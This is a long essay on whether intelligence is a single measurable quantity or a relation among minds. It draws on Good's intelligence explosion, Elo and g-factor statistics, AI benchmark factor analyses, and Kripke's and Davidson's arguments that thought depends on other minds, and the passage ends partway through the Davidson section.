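# Is intelligence a single quantity or a relation among minds?

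## What the two models of intelligence claim

Intelligence, in the everyday sense, is the ability to learn, to reason and to solve unfamiliar problems. On one account it is an amount that each person, animal or machine has, so in principle one could rank them all from least to most intelligent. On the other account it arises between minds when they argue, teach one another and divide up work, so it is a mistake to look for it in a single mind. Psychologists and philosophers have long argued over versions of this disagreement, which now matters in practice because forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) rest on one account or the other. A machine might go on adding to its intelligence alone if intelligence is an amount inside it, but an isolated machine should sooner or later stop improving if intelligence arises between minds.

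### Good's machine

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the first account its best-known form. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". Axios, in *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), used the phrase to describe machines speeding up their own development, which leading AI developers say is beginning.

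Good's definition uses no overall score; it compares a machine with people activity by activity and requires the machine to do better at all of them. This is a comparison of ability profiles, which are lists of separate scores, one for each kind of task. One system dominates another if it is at least as good on every task and better on some. Suppose a person scores 5 for arithmetic, 7 for translation and 4 for designing machines. A machine that scores 9, 8 and 6 dominates that person, so we can rank it higher without weighting the tasks. A machine that scores 9, 8 and 3 does not, and we can't say which of the two is more intelligent until someone weights the tasks. A scalar avoids this problem because it is a single number, and any two numbers can be compared.

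So the argument can start without treating intelligence as a single quantity. It depends on only one ability in the profile, designing machines. A machine that was better than people at designing machines but very bad at poetry would set off the same sequence, provided that each new machine was better at design than its designer.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) finds it most natural to read Good as assuming one unambiguous general intelligence that machines can possess, though he allows in a note that a restatement without it may be possible. Good's other remarks favour Thorstad's reading. Good thought that a machine of ordinary human intellect would probably become ultraintelligent at double the cost. His earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), placed a small lizard, a human baby and the baby Newton on a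 single scale of "latent intelligence", with a price for each step up.

Claims about speed are also hard to make without a number. Thorstad points out that growth can be relative or absolute. In relative terms, a rise from 1 unit to 2 equals a rise from 2 to 4, while in absolute terms it equals a rise from 2 to 3. Dominance supports neither comparison, because it shows only that the later machine is better, not by how much. Good doesn't need a scalar to predict that machines would overtake people, but anyone who predicts an accelerating rise needs a quantity that accelerates, whether intelligence itself or something it produces.

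Good expected his machine to interact with other minds. It would learn from an instructor much as a child does, and later teach the instructor. Until it existed, he thought, people and machines in close partnership would probably perform the best intellectual feats. In the 1962 essay he also imagined several machines exchanging messages so fast that they act as one, and wrote that it would then be "a matter of definition whether we had one machine or several".

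### The relational picture

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), three members of a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence, argue for the second account in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They describe the usual forecast as one titanic mind that pulls itself up to godlike ability, and they think this forecast is almost certainly wrong at its root. They write that intelligence is "high-dimensional and relational". They doubt that "human scale" is a definite level that a machine could be above or below, because human intelligence is already a property of collectives.

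They argue largely from history. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new kinds of social unit and owed nothing to better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let knowledge build up over generations without anyone having to rebuild all of it. Writing, law and bureaucracy then stored social intelligence in institutions that outlast their members. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who keeps grain accounts without understanding what the accounts do for the wider economy, and they say the accounting system was functionally more intelligent than the scribe.

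Evans and colleagues place present-day AI in the same series. A language model is a program trained to predict the next word of a text, and it writes by repeatedly adding its prediction to the text and predicting again. Because language models learn from an enormous stock of human writing, Evans and colleagues regard them as social intelligence in stored form. A reasoning model is a language model whose further training leads it to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Evans and colleagues report that reasoning models produce something like a debate among several viewpoints, which they call a society of thought. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps with little human direction between them, usually with tools such as a web browser or the means to run code. Evans and colleagues expect agents to split into copies, hand out subtasks and merge the results, so that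 intelligence would grow the way a city does.

Evans and colleagues also published the piece in *Science* in March 2026 as an editorial, and it is best read as a statement of a position. They explicitly make their forecast conditional on AI following the path of earlier transitions. The scribe is a good example of a system accomplishing what none of its members understands, but a much weaker example of something *only* a system of many people could accomplish. One clerk with a vast memory and a great deal of time might keep the accounts of all Sumer and understand the economy as well. Human beings have never had such a clerk, so the historical record cannot settle what one could do.

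### Two denials in one phrase

If intelligence is "high-dimensional," one number cannot express it. If it is also "relational," it does not belong to a single mind at all, because a relational property is one that a thing has only in relation to other things, as a person is a sibling only in relation to a brother or sister.

Agüera y Arcas has argued for both, on different grounds. In *Is There Anything “Artificial” About Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), he told Julien Crockett that he does not think intelligence is a single quantity. He accepts that people's scores on different mental tests are correlated, partly because brain damage tends to hurt many abilities at once. But he says everyone knows somebody who is brilliant at one thing and bad at another, and in his experience the most brilliant people are the least well-rounded. These observations are about individual minds and would hold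 even for people who never met.

His argument for the other denial is about what people do together. In a talk that the Harvard Gazette reported in *Artificial intelligence may not be artificial* (2025), he said that individual humans "are not very smart" and that none of them could transplant an organ or travel to the moon alone. Specialisation and the capacity to model what other people think make such things possible. In *AI Is Evolving*, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika add the example of Humanity's Last Exam, a test for AI systems with questions from nearly 1,000 experts in more than 100 fields. A classicist might translate the exam's Palmyrene inscription and an ornithologist might answer its question about a hummingbird's tendons, but Agüera y Arcas and Manyika suspect that the median person would score close to zero. "Human level" on this exam could therefore mean a score near zero or near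 full marks, depending on whether it refers to one person or to humanity.

Since the denials are independent, there are four possible positions:

| | Belongs to one mind | Belongs to a relation among minds |
|---|---|---|
| **One number** | Digit span: the longest string of digits a person can repeat from memory | A chess rating |
| **A profile** | One person's separate marks for arithmetic, drawing and French | What a transplant team can do: match a donor, keep the organ alive, operate, prevent rejection |

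The digit span example fits Good's argument as Thorstad reads it, and the school marks fit the sparer reading. The transplant team fits the view of Evans and colleagues. The chess rating deserves a longer look because people tend to assume that a single number must describe a single thing.

The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, gives each player one number. The gap between two players' numbers predicts how they will fare against each other. If D is the first player's rating minus the second's, the first player's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

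E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a lead of 200 points, the exponent is −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316. The expected score is then 1/1.316, or about 0.76, which is roughly seven and a half points from ten games. The international chess federation, FIDE, uses printed tables, and FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system* describes the formula as a close approximation to them. The regulations of FIDE (2023) give the same 0.76 for a lead of 198 to 206 points.

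After a game, the rating changes by a constant, K, times the difference between the actual and the expected score. With K at 10, the favourite in this example gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. The quality of the moves has no effect except through the result. If every player in the pool received an extra 500 points, no prediction would change. A rating of 2500 is a single number, but it has meaning only in relation to the other players in the pool.

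Whether one number per player is enough is a further, factual question. Suppose Anna leads Boris by 200 points and Boris leads Clara by 200. Anna then leads Clara by 400, so the formula gives Anna an expected score of 0.91 against Clara. If Clara beats Anna most of the time, because her style troubles Anna, no three ratings will fit all the results.

The rating and the transplant team are relational in different ways. A chess rating is relational because it compares players. If the world champion were alone on an island, her rating would mean little, but she could play as well as before. The team's ability is relational because its members produce it together, and it disappears if they stop cooperating. Only this second kind of relation casts doubt on whether a machine could be intelligent alone. Even if every measure of intelligence were a comparison with other minds, it would not follow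 that a mind needs others to think well.

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, a solitary machine could still improve on every one of them. People who fear superintelligence often make this point themselves. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a page in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that it is not, but adds that animal intelligence is not a scalar either and humans have still far surpassed chimpanzees.

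### Three claims to keep apart

The relational picture, when people use it against Good, bundles together three claims that could be true or false separately.

One claim is that cognitive output, such as proofs, designs and discoveries, depends on interaction between minds. The transplant team makes this hard to deny for human beings as they are, but it is harder to say why minds depend on each other. If the reason is that a person has a short life and a small memory, the dependence may not carry over to machines. Good estimated that a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime, and remarked that a machine of his day could already store as many. Agüera y Arcas and Manyika themselves credit language models with far more breadth than any single person. If the reason is instead that any thinker, however large, is bad at finding its own mistakes, then machines would still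 depend on other minds no matter how capable they became.

The next claim is that an isolated superintelligence would plateau. This means a system far above human ability that exchanges nothing with other minds after some starting point. If it has already absorbed most of what humanity ever wrote, it takes a great deal of other people's thinking into isolation with it. "Plateau" can mean that ability stops rising or that it rises ever more slowly. Slowing growth doesn't imply a limit. A logarithm, for example, rises ever more slowly but eventually passes every level. A plateau also doesn't have to be low. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that AI may run into bottlenecks and plateaus, but says there is no reason they should lie close to the human range.

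The last claim responds to the objection that an isolated machine, lacking critics, could escape its dependence on other minds by simulating a thousand scientists who disagree with one another. According to the claim, the machine would still need many minds and would only have moved them inside itself.

Whether that works depends on what "dependence" means. Dependence on outside minds means that a mind's thinking needs other minds that exist separately from it. A mathematician depends on outside minds if it takes a colleague to find the errors in her proof. Dependence on a many-minds structure means that good thinking needs several interacting viewpoints, whether in one mind or many. The mathematician could meet that need alone by writing the proof and then attacking it as a hostile referee would.

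If good thinking needs only the structure, the rejoinder is correct, and the machine can keep improving alone because it already has the many viewpoints it needs. If good thinking needs outside minds, the simulation fails, but then someone has to explain what a real colleague supplies that a simulated one cannot. Good's remark about definitions also complicates this question. A machine that runs a thousand copies of itself in constant contact might count as one mind or as a thousand. If it counts as a thousand, each copy has 999 other minds outside it, even though the machine as a whole has no contact with any outside mind.

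## Measuring intelligence with a single number

Numbers can represent any ranking of a finite list of systems that meets two conditions. For every pair, one system ranks above the other or they tie, and if A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C. Anyone can draw up such a ranking, but it is much harder to find one that doesn't depend on who drew it up.

Suppose three systems take two tests, each marked out of ten. System A scores 9 and 4, B scores 6 and 6, and C scores 5 and 3. A and B both dominate C, because each beats it on both tests, so both finish above it whatever the weights (as long as no weight is negative). But neither A nor B dominates the other. If the first test has weight w and the second has weight 1 − w, their totals are

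A: 9w + 4(1 − w) = 4 + 5w

B: 6w + 6(1 − w) = 6

In a weighted average, A, with marks of 9 and 4, beats B, with 6 and 6, only when the first test gets more than 0.4 of the weight. Equal weights put A first, by 6.5 to 6, while giving the first test a third of the weight puts B first, by 6 to about 5.7. We could also multiply the two marks, which ties A and B at 36, or judge each system by its worse mark, which puts B first by 6 to 4. C comes last under all of these methods.

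How much this matters depends on how often pairs like A and B turn up. If systems that do well on one test nearly always do well on the other, most pairs will look like A and C, and almost any sensible weighting will rank the systems in nearly the same order. So one can defend a single number either by finding weights that nobody has to choose or by showing that the choice makes little difference.

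### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried the first way in 2007. They started from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula, which they called universal intelligence. As Leike and Hutter (2015) restate it in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, it amounts to

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

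where the sum runs over every computable environment ν.

The letter π stands for the agent's policy, a rule that gives its next action after any history of actions and observations. The score therefore depends on what the agent does, not on its internal design. An environment is any system that takes in the agent's actions, sends back observations and rewards, and could be simulated by a computer program, such as a maze, a card game or a market. V(π, ν) is the agent's expected total reward in environment ν, on a scale from 0 to 1, usually with later rewards counting for less.

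K(ν) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program. This weighting is a version of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simple explanations, and it keeps the sum finite even though there are infinitely many environments. Nobody can calculate a real agent's score, because no program can compute K for every environment, so the formula serves as a definition to reason with. The highest possible score belongs to a theoretical agent that Hutter named AIXI, which no computer could run.

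The formula still depends on the choice of a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Moving to another machine changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a translator between the two. A few hundred bits are negligible when compressing a very long text, but even one bit can change an intelligence ranking.

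For example, A's marks can be converted to rewards of 0.9 and 0.4, and B's to 0.6 and 0.6, with the two tests treated as the only environments. If the first test has a 2-bit program and the second a 1-bit program, the weights are ¼ and ½, so A scores 0.425 and B scores 0.45. On a machine where the lengths are swapped, A scores 0.55 and B still scores 0.45.

Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer could follow, even "do nothing", some reference machine puts its score as close as you like to the maximum. AIXI itself can score close to the minimum if its expectations are based on one reference machine and its score on another. Their proof gives a heavy weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some chosen policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An agent that expects this punishment never tries anything else, so it never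 learns that the punishment isn't real.

Leike and Hutter also showed that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments, so dominance can't rank agents there either. If two agents behave differently at some point, some environment leads both of them to that point, then rewards the first agent's choice forever and never rewards the second's. With a long enough list of tests, A would no longer dominate even C. Good must have had a limited list of activities in mind when he required his machine to beat people at every intellectual activity.

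These environments are contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines favouring them are unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Leike and Hutter describe how Markus Müller tried to single out machines that other machines can simulate with short programs, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. We could demand a short translator to some machine we trust, but then we have to choose that machine. In practice people choose weights by looking at the world they live in, which can be reasonable, but the mathematics doesn't determine those weights.

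Universal intelligence is relative to a set of environments and a way of weighting them, but that does not make it relational in the sense that matters to Evans and colleagues. An agent alone in a maze has a score on each reference machine, and no second mind is involved. Some computable environments contain opponents or partners, and an agent that handles them badly loses reward. But those other minds are part of the test, as a chess opponent is, and the agent may do all of its own thinking.

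### The g factor

Psychologists arrived at a single number by testing people. In 1904, Charles Spearman, a British psychologist, observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look quite different. He suggested that one underlying quantity, which he called g, explained the pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that later researchers found the same positive correlations across many populations and sets of tests.

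The usual way to extract one number from such scores starts by putting every test on the same scale, with an average of 0 and the same spread. A computer then looks for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person, with the squares of the weights fixed to add up to 1. This sum is the first principal component. When all the tests correlate positively, all its weights are positive, so it works much like an average. If K tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for

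(1 + (K − 1)r) / K

of the total variation. For ten tests that correlate at 0.5, this is 55%. Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical range for human tests. Factor analysis, a closely related method, first sets aside whatever is peculiar to each test and describes only the variation that tests share, so its percentages aren't directly comparable.

With g, the weights come from the data, though someone still has to choose the tests. In humans, that choice seems to matter surprisingly little. Krakauer cites work in which separately designed sets of tests gave g factors that correlated above 0.95. He also cites evidence that g predicts education, job performance and health, so g is a real and useful regularity.

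The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that this pattern need not have one cause, because overlapping tests would also produce it. If a mind consisted of 100 small, unrelated processes and each test drew on 60 of them at random, any two tests would share about 36 processes, so their scores would correlate at about 36/60, or 0.6. By the formula above, the first component of ten such tests would account for 64% of the variation, more than g usually does, even though nothing in this mind corresponds to general intelligence.

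Krakauer lists other explanations for the correlations between test scores. Under mutualism, abilities start out separate and help one another grow, as when a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from books. Under process overlap theory, different tests use some of the same mental processes, so a weakness in one process lowers many scores. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, the statistical summary, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes the correlations. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but it doesn't establish psychological g.

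The g factor is also of limited use for understanding a machine that keeps improving, because it describes differences within a population (as does the c factor, its proposed counterpart for groups). If everybody gained ten points on every test, the correlations between tests would stay the same. A large g factor shows that abilities are correlated, but not how far any of them can rise.

### One number for AI systems

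AI developers mostly compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. New models soon reach nearly full marks on old benchmarks, so models from different years have often never taken the same test. The research institute Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index to get around this. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows

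score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a lead of one unit gives 73% and a lead of two gives 88%. The computer searches for the values that best reproduce 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still end up on one scale if a chain of other models and benchmarks connects them.

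As with Elo ratings, adding the same amount to every value on the scale changes no prediction, so Ho and colleagues had to choose a zero point. They set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. For the public index, Epoch AI rescaled the scores so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150.

The fit is good for such a simple model. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, the predictions account for 81% of the variation on average. The capability numbers also track the length of the tasks that an AI model can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Ho and colleagues nevertheless write that one number "of course" can't cleanly capture what a model can do, and say they chose it for simplicity. They also note that splitting a benchmark in two would roughly double its weight,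 even though the AI models hadn't changed.

The differences between models' scores are harder to interpret than their order. The best models' scores rose almost linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. Under the conversion that Ho and colleagues fitted, that gain multiplies the length of the tasks that models can complete by about 7.6 every year. The same progress therefore looks linear on one scale and exponential on the other, although both scales rank the models in the same order. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* similarly argues that equal intervals on the Elo and IQ scales needn't be equal amounts of ability.

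#### How much one factor explains

Several researchers have analysed models' benchmark scores the way psychologists analyse people's test scores. Krakauer used 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used 96 model configurations, each a model at one setting of reasoning effort, with complete scores on twelve benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers more models, and Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* covers a wider mix of benchmarks but estimates many missing scores.

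| Analysis | Share of the first component or factor | After adjusting for release date |
|---|---|---|
| Krakauer: 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% of all variation | 77% of all variation |
| Zhu: 96 configurations, 12 benchmarks | 79% of all variation; 74.5% of shared variation | 59.6% of shared variation |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*: 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% of all variation | – |
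| Epoch AI: benchmarks created since 2023 | About half of all variation | – |

Most of these figures are higher than the human ones, partly because the first component's share of the variation tends to be larger when there are fewer tests. Even with four completely unrelated tests, it would account for a quarter of the variation. The higher figures therefore don't show that AI has a purer general intelligence than people do.

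Release date matters more, because newer models beat older ones at almost everything, and this alone will produce positive correlations between benchmarks. In the same way, height correlates strongly with vocabulary among children aged three to fifteen, because older children are taller and know more words. The right-hand column shows the results after the researchers subtract the trend with release date. The share falls, but one component still dominates. Zhu's estimate of the fall is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from a rise of about 5 percentage points to a fall of about 33.

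Kearns (2026) found a related result in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, using an older leaderboard that listed each model's size. The dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for size. According to Zhu, adjusting for size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48. The adjusted figures aren't necessarily more accurate. Newer and larger models really are more capable, as Zhu points out, so subtracting the trend removes real progress along with everything else that changes over time.

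#### What one number leaves out

Ho and colleagues looked at where their single number predicts badly. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, and worse on GeoBench, which requires interpreting images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Epoch AI found a second component with high weights on tasks that a model carries out over many steps and negative weights on vision and difficult mathematics. This component is called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all Claudes. The component was only just large enough to distinguish from noise.

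After Krakauer subtracted the first component, seven of the ten correlations turned negative, which he reads as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. Most of this effect comes from the subtraction itself. His first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average. The remainders must then roughly add up to zero, which forces their average correlation to about −0.25, close to the −0.24 he found. His date-adjusted scores give a better clue to specialisation. School arithmetic correlates strongly with coding (0.90), and competition mathematics with graduate-level science (0.86), but arithmetic correlates much less with graduate-level science (0.47). Krakauer also reports that the first component's share fell to 64% when reasoning models arrived, but that figure is based on only four models.

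Zhu tested whether dimensions beyond the average help predict benchmark scores. He hid one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. For four benchmarks meant to resemble paid professional work, a plain average of the others accounted for 77% of the variation, and a three-factor summary accounted for 81%. The advantage disappeared when he used prediction methods built on decision trees, which fitted these benchmarks less well overall. So the extra dimensions are probably real, but among current models they improve only slightly on predictions from the average.

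Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce this pattern. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on everything, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In the "contingent" world, abilities are separate, and developers work on each of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores look much the same in both. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Psychologists face the same problem with g, but AI developers can run experiments that psychologists cannot run on people. They could train a model hard on one ability and see which others improve.

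### The many-dimensions objection

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017), the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that there is no ladder of intelligence for machines to climb. If there were, he wrote, we could rank the eight animals he named, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel, but he knew of no evidence for such a ranking. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but nobody would call squirrels cleverer than people. Kelly concluded that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept, and added that every design involves trade-offs, so no mind can be the best at everything.

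Kelly's examples support the first part of his argument but not the conclusion. System A is better than system C, even though no single scale ranks them, because A does better on both tests. The point about trade-offs holds when memory and computing power are fixed, since improving one ability may well weaken another, but a machine with more memory and computing power can improve at both. Successive AI models have improved on most benchmarks together. Kelly also predicted that no single machine would do everything better than people. He may be right, but the prediction doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions.

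Chilson and Schwitzgebel's *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026) defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, but denies that anyone can list and weight all the goals and environments in a non-arbitrary way. If one model of intelligence gives a system a score of 3.56, they argue, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different score. Leike and Hutter's theorem supports this argument, since it showed that even a weighting designed to be universal depends on an arbitrary choice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange", with abilities far above and far below the human level in the same system, sometimes in the same subject. They therefore think we shouldn't dismiss a system over one silly mistake or be much impressed by its IQ score.

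Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that the more weakly abilities correlate, the more information a single scale loses. The loss therefore depends on what we compare. Among AI models the correlations are strong, so a single number loses little. When models are compared with people, the correlations can even be negative. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, tried to place both on Epoch AI's scale and found that one number couldn't represent them. No single ranking of benchmarks from easy to hard fits both groups. Most people get nearly full marks on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, where many models struggle. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four possible answers each, skilled people from outside the field scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing, while the best model scored 94.6%.

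The lab replaced the one number with four. By its estimates, at the end of August 2026 the best AI models were above every human group in scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. In solving abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. These estimates are fragile because scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and the researchers had to add assumptions, for example that experts are at least as good as average people at every skill. Four of the ten runs gave a different result, with the best AI models still below the average person on puzzles. But the reversal between people and AI models is visible in the raw scores, so it doesn't depend on these estimates.

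Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defends ordinary talk of intelligence by comparing it with physical strength. Different measures of strength correlate, so it is useful to call one person stronger than another, even without believing in a single substance called strength. One of his readers similarly argues that talk of g need only imply that there are some correlations and that they likely have common causes. The comparison with strength is a good answer to people who say that intelligence doesn't exist because it has many parts. It works less well across very different kinds of things, where the correlations may fail. A crane can lift far more than a gymnast but can't do a pull-up. We can still call the crane stronger if we mean that it lifts heavier loads, but that compares them on one task rather than on strength in general.

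Naming the task also makes sense of the reply on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that humans far surpass chimpanzees even though animal intelligence isn't a scalar. Humans surpassed other animals by being much better at a few things, such as making tools and planning, that bring control over everything else. Squirrels are still better at finding acorns, but that gives them no control over what happens to the forests. Someone worried about superintelligence can weight abilities by how much control they bring, and this weighting isn't arbitrary, because their worry is about control. The comparison with chimpanzees shows that such a gap can exist without a scalar, but not that one will open between machines and people.

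It is also a comparison between species. The people who surpassed chimpanzees had language, teachers and tools that earlier generations had invented, and Evans and colleagues would attribute their advantage to these. It is much less clear how far one person who grew up without any of them would surpass one chimpanzee.

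## Whether thought itself requires other minds

A person who grew up without language, teachers or tools would lack most of what other people know. Several twentieth-century philosophers went further and argued that someone who had never had contact with other minds would have no thoughts at all, or none with definite content. If they were right, all thinking, good or bad, would depend on other minds.

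The philosophers made a constitutive claim, that other minds are part of what it takes for something to be a thought. Marriage is part of what it takes to be a widow in the same way, so a woman who never married can't be one, however closely her life resembles a widow's. The claim that minds develop through contact with others is a different, causal claim, and it is plainly true of human beings. Similarly, most people learn to swim from somebody else, but a person who worked out the strokes alone would still be swimming.

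The claim that thought constitutively requires other minds might rule out a mind that never had contact with others but allow one that had contact and lost it, just as a widow must have had a spouse but doesn't have one now. A superintelligence that cuts itself off only after some starting point may well be a mind of the second kind.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke drew an argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Kripke didn't clearly endorse it, and many scholars doubt that Wittgenstein would have.

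Suppose Jones has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Somebody asks him for 68 + 57, and he answers 125. A sceptic tells him that he should have said 5, because in the past he always used "+" to mean a different function, quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* gives Kripke's definition:

x ⊕ y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x ⊕ y = 5, otherwise

All of Jones's past answers fit both functions. Nobody would believe the sceptic, but it is surprisingly hard to say what fact about Jones makes the sceptic wrong. The sceptic grants that Jones has a perfect memory and makes no slips in arithmetic. The argument then runs as follows:

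1. If Jones means plus, some fact about him makes this so, and that fact settles what he ought to answer in cases he has never met.
2. His past answers are not that fact, because they fit quus equally well.
3. An instruction in his head is not that fact either. Jones might say that he adds by counting out two heaps of marbles, pushing them together and counting the result. But perhaps by "count" he meant "quount", which gives a different result for large heaps. Any further instruction raises the same problem.
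4. Nor can the fact be his dispositions, meaning the answers he would give if someone asked. He would die before finishing some sums, and he may be disposed to make mistakes. In any case, dispositions describe what he would say, not what he ought to say.
5. So no fact about Jones, considered alone, makes it true that he means plus.

Kripke's sceptic also denies that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic mental state, because it seems mysterious how a state of a finite mind could contain the answers to infinitely many sums.

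The argument applies to thoughts as well as words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that intentions and beliefs, like rules, fit some situations and not others. For example, going to the theatre on Wednesday fits an intention to go that day, but staying at home doesn't. If nothing about Jones settles which rule he is following, nothing may settle what he intends or believes either.

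The solution that Kripke attributed to Wittgenstein involves other people. It accepts step 5 but denies that words therefore mean nothing. We say that Jones means plus when his answers agree with ours often enough, and we don't need a deeper fact to justify saying so. But this test can't be applied to one person considered alone. If a Robinson Crusoe who has been alone since birth calls a blue thing "green", nobody can compare his use with anyone else's, so there is no difference between using the word correctly and seeming to himself to do so.

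In *The Individual Strikes Back*, Blackburn (1984) replied that the sceptic's argument applies equally to a community. A community has also done only a finite number of sums, so perhaps all its members mean a function that differs from addition for numbers too big for any of them to handle. Blackburn compares the members of a community to the successive moments of one person's life. If the members can treat one another as following the same rule, Crusoe can treat his earlier and later selves that way. Agreement is also the wrong standard for arithmetic, because someone who still said that 57 + 68 is 125 would be right even if everybody else suddenly said it was 5.

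Blackburn takes an example from the philosopher Michael Dummett, in which a Crusoe who has been alone since birth finds a Rubik's cube on the beach and learns to solve it whenever he likes, perhaps by consulting diagrams he has drawn. He seems to be following a method, and he can tell when he has made a mistake because the colours don't match. Blackburn argues that anyone who uses classifications for a purpose, such as prediction, soon has to admit that those classifications can be wrong. If Crusoe stores 68 coconuts and then 57 more, but writes down that he has 5, he will discover his mistake when he has eaten five and the heap has hardly shrunk.

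Blackburn also defends dispositions against part of step 4. A glass is fragile even if it would decay before it could reach Alpha Centauri and break on a rock there. Similarly, Jones's dispositions may settle the answer to a sum he will never live to finish, because the answer is the one he would accept if he repeated his usual procedures enough times. As for mistakes, suppose Jones says 6 + 5 is 10 and 6 + 6 is 11. If he would withdraw these answers after checking, that disposition is evidence that he means plus.

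Blackburn agrees with Kripke that dispositions don't explain why Jones *ought* to stick to the function he meant. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* gives up the idea that meaning sets a standard of correctness. On its account, meaning consists in agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker such as Crusoe, in dispositions that stay stable over time. The "ought" is still hard to explain, but it is as hard to explain for a community as for Crusoe, so this difficulty gives us no reason to think that only communities can follow rules.

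Kripke's argument doesn't rule out thought in physical isolation. He allowed that we can describe Crusoe as following rules, even if he has been alone since birth, but thought that in doing so we take him into our community and apply our own criteria. Blackburn replies that we also use our own criteria when we say there is a tree on the island, and the tree would be there whatever we said.

Pears raised another difficulty for a castaway who once had company. In *Man as the Measure*, his review of Kripke's book, he asked whether Crusoe's use of words might change without Crusoe noticing. This could certainly happen, and it would make Crusoe's words unreliable over time, but it wouldn't show that he had stopped thinking.

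### Davidson's triangle

On Kripke's account, a speaker has to use words much as a community does. The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought one other person would be enough, and that the two needn't share a language. If the only people in the world were a speaker of Sherpa and a speaker of English, they could still learn to understand each other. But he thought the other person must be real and the two must have communicated.

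Davidson (2001), *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective*, contains two arguments that thought requires other minds. The first is about what determines which thing a thought is about. A dog that has learned to expect food when a bell rings will salivate at the sound. The bell makes the air vibrate, the vibration stimulates nerves in the dog's ears, and the dog would salivate just the same if something else produced the vibration. Nothing in the dog's response determines whether it is a response to the bell, the air or the nerves. We say the dog responds to the bell because bells are what *we* notice.

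Suppose a child is learning the word "table" from a teacher. The child responds to tables, the teacher responds to tables, and each responds to the other's responses. The causal chains leading to the child and the teacher meet at the table, so the child's word is about the table. Davidson called this triangulation, after the method of locating a distant object by sighting it from two places. He claimed that without a second creature, there is no fact about what the first is thinking about, and he stressed that this was not a point about what an observer could find out. Since a thought has to be about something, in his view a creature that had never interacted with another would have no thoughts.

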